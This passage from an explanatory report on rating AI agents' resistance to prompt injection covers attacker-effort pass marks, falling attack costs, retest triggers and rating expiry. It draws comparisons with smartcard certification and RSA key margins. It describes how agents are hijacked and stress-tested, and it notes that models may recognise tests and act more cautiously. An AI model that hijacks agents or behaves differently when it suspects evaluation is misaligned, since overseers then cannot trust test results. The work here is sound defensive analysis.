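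The minimum is not always binding either, since a developer may release a model whose robustness score has dropped. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that jailbreak resistance had regressed in the GPT-6.2 models. The company made them more cautious about high-risk requests and released them in November. Jailbreak resistance matters less to the office assistant, though, than resistance to injection.

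When developers find a weakness through injection tests, they have several options short of cancelling the product. With dots, OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, kept some known weaknesses under review and went ahead with the product. Other measures put part of the burden on users. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes "Elevated Risk" labels, which warn people before potentially dangerous actions. OpenAI announced them alongside Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits what ChatGPT can do. Lockdown Mode is the stronger measure because it gives attackers fewer opportunities, while a label works only if the user reads it and knows what to do next.

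A confirmation policy falls somewhere in between. In workplace tests that used ambiguous instructions instead of an attacker, the policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose rate was already low. The policy has a further weakness against an attacker because it is an instruction to the model. An injection that makes the model misread what the user wants may also make it act as if the user had already agreed. OpenAI adds a separate reviewing model that can block some actions, so an attacker at least has to deceive two models.

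None of these responses delayed deployment, though OpenAI already uses delay for a related risk. An Astra-class model must go through alignment evaluations, which can block its use, and then a period of restricted deployment before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. Companies also limit who gets a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A developer could limit permissions in the same way, giving everyone an assistant that summarises but offering payments only to customers whose accounting systems enforce their own limits.

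### What official guidance asks for

Public guidance is more specific about how to attack an agent than about how much attacker effort it should withstand. Based on its hijacking tests, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, argued for adaptive attacks, repeated attempts and separate results for each attacker goal. A tester who followed this advice still wouldn't know whether to stop after 25 attempts or 25,000. Britain's AI Security Institute wants developers to state the requirement first, but lets them choose the level.

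OWASP, a professional body whose lists of common software weaknesses guide many security teams, ranked the hijacking of an agent's goals first in its 2026 list of risks for agentic applications. The list suggests countermeasures but doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which developers and standards bodies have to interpret.

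Europe's certification schemes and its testing rules for banks set specific figures, but not with prompt injection in mind. A bank could spend the mandatory 12 weeks testing its whole organisation and still have no rule for how many injection attempts its customer assistant should withstand.

### Whether to publish a pass mark

The best reason to publish a required level of attacker effort is that it constrains developers when they are most tempted to lower their standards. A team that finds an attack needing "significant setup" after announcing a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that the setup is significant enough. If the team had already published a requirement of two weeks of expert work, someone could check the attack against that figure. A published level would also help buyers, because a company choosing an assistant for its payments department can do little with a claim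 that a model is the most robust its maker has released.

One objection to a pass mark is that developers would tune their agents to the test. This already happens without one, intentionally or not, because the same automated attackers supply both training material and test results. Fixed benchmarks are especially vulnerable. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and almost anything would now meet a threshold on either. A threshold stated as an attacker's budget lasts longer because testers can use whatever attack works. They also need an attacker that the model hasn't trained against. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed test set came from a separate attacker whose output was never used in training.

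A harder problem is that the model may recognise a test. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with new models and found signs of this in 8.83% of Astra's runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. Those tasks weren't injection tests, and nobody knows how much recognising a test changes an agent's response to a malicious email. But an agent that suspects a test may be more cautious than it would be in real use, and a test is easier to recognise when every third message in the inbox is an attack.

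Publication might also help attackers, which is partly why OpenAI releases only a summary of its fuller internal report on safeguards. This is a sound reason to withhold descriptions of working attacks and the conditions that make them succeed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the level of effort an agent withstands. Smartcard makers have advertised their evaluation levels for years, and knowing that a card resists High attackers doesn't show a thief how to break it. Publishing that an agent withstands $20,000 of effort may even deter some criminals, though they might target a competitor's customers instead. A developer could publish the required effort, the testers' budget and the verdict, and keep the attacks private.

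Differences between products are a good reason to reject a single threshold for all models. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, while most attacks succeeded in another, so any single figure for the model would have been wrong for at least one of them. The threshold has to be set for a particular agent with particular permissions. Companies that build on someone else's model therefore have more work to do, because the model maker can't test tools it has never seen.

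A rigid threshold could make users less safe. Suppose a vendor sets a limit of 5% on Gray Swan's test while its assistant runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27.0%. Astra scored 8.5%, so the limit would block the upgrade and leave customers with the more vulnerable model. The vendor could avoid this by applying the threshold to permissions instead of model upgrades. It could install Astra at once and leave payments switched off until the assistant passes.

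## How long a rating stays valid

A vendor that sets a pass mark also has to decide how long a pass stays valid. A rating describes how much effort an attack took on the day of the test. The effort needed usually falls afterwards, even if the agent doesn't change.

### Why attacks get easier after the test

Ratings fall most sharply when an attack is published. The rating for the electromagnetic-pulse attack on a car's computer, for example, dropped from 27 points to 11. Breier and Hou therefore advise rating such an attack from the start as if the attacker were following a published procedure, unless evidence shows that each attacker has to repeat the original work. Cars stay in service for well over a decade, which is long enough for a procedure to reach people who couldn't have invented it. A prompt injection spreads faster because it is only text and can be reused without a workshop.

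Shared tools and notes have a milder effect. In Google DeepMind's agent-swarm study, a ready-made collection of strategies helped a weaker attacker much more than a stronger one. Researchers have slowed this kind of sharing by keeping their best attackers private, though a leak could quickly make them available. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open adaptive attacker they could reproduce, and it broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

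Better attacking models reduce the effort needed for a successful attack, even without new methods. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the resistance of the defender, also Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 73% to 34% at 150 queries. If each query has a constant chance of success, Argon would need about 44 queries to succeed as often as the weaker attacker did with 150.

Google's filters may stop outsiders from using Argon this way, but nobody can impose such filters on a model people run on their own computers. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. With 150 queries, the larger open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target in the swarm study.

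Defenders improve too, and a vendor that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon would more than recover the loss. But the vendor would have to test again, because the old rating doesn't apply to the new model.

### A $13,000 attack one year later

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

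If attack costs fell at the 13-fold rate, an attack that costs $D_0$ at release would cost

$$D(t) = \frac{D_0}{13^t}$$

after $t$ years. A $13,000 attack would cost $1,000 after one year and $77 after two. By the earlier break-even sum, an attack on version A of the office assistant, which only summarises, can repay about $900 of development cost. At release, the $13,000 attack is too expensive by a factor of 14. It would start to pay about two weeks after the assistant's first anniversary.

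How fast costs will fall is uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some performance levels. After a year, the $13,000 attack would cost about $2,800 at Roodman and Bye's slower rate and about $170 at their faster rate. If an attack needs the newest model, its cost will probably fall at closer to the faster rate.

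Benchmark cost is also only a proxy for attack cost. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none measures skill at deceiving another model. Some of the attacker's costs may not fall at all. Running the target accounted for $1.60 of the earlier $60 estimate for 320 queries. If that amount stays fixed and the rest falls 13-fold a year, the total is about $6 after one year and $1.90 after two, by which time most of it is the cost of running the target.

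Account bans do much more to slow the fall in the cost of an attack. If a provider closes each $20 account after ten queries, the same search costs about $700 today and would still cost about $650 in a year. Defences that make an attacker replace accounts therefore stay effective longer than those that make an attack take more computing time.

The proxy can also make a rating look safer than it is. Falling prices make known attacks cheaper, but a better model can find attacks that the old one would have missed no matter how much the attacker spent.

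### The margin in a cryptographic key

Cryptographers deal with falling attack costs by starting with an enormous margin. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number $N$ into its two prime factors. The key length is the size of $N$ in bits. For the best publicly known factoring method, the work grows roughly as

$$W(N) \approx \exp\left[\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right]$$

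With this formula, a designer can estimate the effort for keys that nobody has broken.

| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | public record from February 2020 |
| 862 bits | 0.39 | record of 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 1 | record of 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | old keys, some still in use |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | recommended minimum |

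*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the 2020 factoring record stood for more than six years before two new records were set 16 days apart. Eric Lu of Cognition set the first with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second with Claude. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics cards, and the run took ten days and about 30 card-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The mathematics was already known, but the agents reduced the expert labour needed to make it run fast on available hardware.

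Keys of 1,024 bits have little margin left. Thirty times the work is about 900 card-years, which 10,000 graphics cards could finish in about a month. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, have since found ways to attack these keys with even less work, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

The September records made almost no difference to the security of 2,048-bit keys. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post on the first of them, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 10 billion times as much work as factoring the 862-bit number. The formula above gives about 90 billion, but the ninefold difference hardly matters when the margin is this large. Even if the effort needed for factoring fell 13-fold every year, a 2,048-bit key would take more than nine years to become as easy to factor as the 896-bit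 number is now.

The formula holds only if nobody finds better mathematical attacks. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. A margin can therefore shrink suddenly even if computing prices stay the same.

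Cryptographers at least had replacements ready, based on different mathematics, and a timetable for adopting them. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, gives the US standards agency's dates as 2030 for discouraging RSA and 2035 for disallowing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to the replacements in several years, but responded to the new findings by moving the date up to the first half of 2027.

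### Why agents have no such estimate

Factoring is one precisely defined problem, and anyone can check the formula against decades of public records. Each new language model is a new problem, and nobody has a formula that predicts from a model's size or training how many queries it takes to hijack it. Even a forecast based on a model's own results can be wrong over a short range, as the one for Gemini 4 Argon was between 150 and 320 queries.

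Agents also lack a public series of records, partly because researchers keep their attackers private. A vendor could start one by putting a frozen copy of its agent online, with invented data, and offering a prize to anyone who hijacks it. If someone claimed a $5,000 prize, an attack probably costs less than that. Repeating the contest every few months on the same copy would show how fast the price falls. An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence of what an attack costs, because skilled attackers may have had better-paid work.

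### What certifiers do when something changes

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* updates the rules for the EU's Common Criteria certificates. When threats change, even an unchanged product may need reassessment. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, extend it, or withdraw it and possibly issue a new one with a different scope.

A reassessment should start with known weaknesses, because new technology can make them easier to exploit. Suppose an evaluator accepted a residual vulnerability in a VAN.5 product because exploiting it took 26 points. If a new tool reduces that to 20, the product no longer meets VAN.5. Similarly, OpenAI accepted some known attacks on its dots because they needed "significant setup". That reason could stop applying, since a better attacking agent might do the setup by itself.

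Under the regulation, a change to the product itself is minor if it doesn't adversely affect the assurance in the certificate, and major if it may. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major one requires re-evaluation. A change with uncertain effects therefore counts as major, which puts the burden on the vendor. The European Commission lists fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities among the major changes and warns that many minor changes can add up to a major one.

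These rules suit a smartcard, which changes little after it leaves the factory, but an agent's vendor may change the model, tools and instructions every few weeks. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-6.2 models about two months after launching dots. An eight-week French time-boxed test that started when dots launched could have ended just as the new models arrived.

Under a literal reading of the EU rules, almost every update to the office assistant would be a major change. A new model may weaken the assistant, and one edited sentence in the developer's instructions may too, because nobody can predict how the edit will affect every injection. A filter added to stop a newly discovered attack would count as a fix for an exploitable vulnerability. If each of these updates required weeks of testing, the vendor would have a strong reason to put off fixing weaknesses.

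### Triggers for a new test

A more workable rule would match the size of the retest to the change. Breier and Hou reopen a decision about a car component in three cases: when the design or the set of likely attackers changes, when there is a new secret or security decision to protect, and when somebody publishes an attack on that family of components. Combined with the EU rules, their list suggests these triggers for the office assistant:

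| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, tool, permission or source of outside content | Full test of the affected scenarios before release |
| Edited instructions or an adjusted filter | Replay past successful attacks, then run a short adaptive search on the most harmful scenarios |
| Ten such edits since the last full test | Full test |
| Published attack on the same model family or type of defence | Adapt the attack to the assistant within days, and score known weaknesses again |
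| Clearly stronger attacking model | Repeat the last automated test with the new attacker |
| Large increase in users | Recalculate the required effort, then test at the new level |

The limit of ten edits is arbitrary, but without some limit, many small changes could turn the assistant into a different product that nobody had fully tested.

"Clearly stronger" also needs a numerical definition. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. A vendor could retest whenever the best available model scores four points higher than the attacker used in the last test. At that pace, this would happen every three to four months. General ability is only a rough guide to skill at injection, so the vendor should also retest if a specialised attacker becomes public.

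User growth affects how long a rating stays valid because the break-even cost of an attack rises with the number of users. For version B, which can send email, that cost would rise from $19,900 at 100,000 users to $199,000 at a million.

A rating stays valid longer for limits enforced outside the model, such as a payment cap in the accounting system. Testers need to recheck the cap mainly when someone changes that system or finds a flaw in it.

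### An expiry date

A vendor may miss some of these events, so a rating also needs an end date. If attack costs fall $r$-fold a year, an agent that must still withstand effort $F$ after $t$ years has to withstand

$$F \times r^t$$

on the day of the test. The suggested requirement for version B included $10,000 of automated search. A stolen mailbox doesn't become less valuable because computing gets cheaper, so the assistant should still withstand $10,000 of search on the last day of its rating.

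| Rating lasts | Test budget if costs fall 4.7-fold a year | 13-fold | 75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $15,000 | $19,000 | $29,000 |
| 6 months | $22,000 | $36,000 | $87,000 |
| 12 months | $47,000 | $130,000 | $750,000 |

Shorter ratings are cheaper to support. At the 13-fold rate, four quarterly tests would cost $76,000 a year for each scenario, compared with $130,000 for one annual test. Quarterly tests can also use newer attackers and depend less on guessing how fast costs fall. Three months is a sensible maximum for version B. Version A, whose suggested requirement is $1,000 of automated search, could have a six-month rating after a test at about $3,600.

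Even the quarterly budget of $19,000 is more than 300 times the roughly $60 spent per scenario in the largest published automated tests. A developer who can't afford that should claim less. If an agent withstands $60 of search today, the developer can claim that it will withstand only about $32 of search three months from now.

The other half of version B's requirement, two weeks of an expert's time, needs a different schedule because an expert's day doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year. Testing by people once a year may be enough, or sooner if somebody discovers a new kind of attack. A year will be too long once models can do most of the expert's work.

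When the assistant's rating expires, the vendor can keep the assistant in use by narrowing what the rating has to cover, as a certification body does when it reissues a certificate with a different scope. For example, until version B passes again, the vendor could let it send email only to addresses that the employee chose before it read any outside content.
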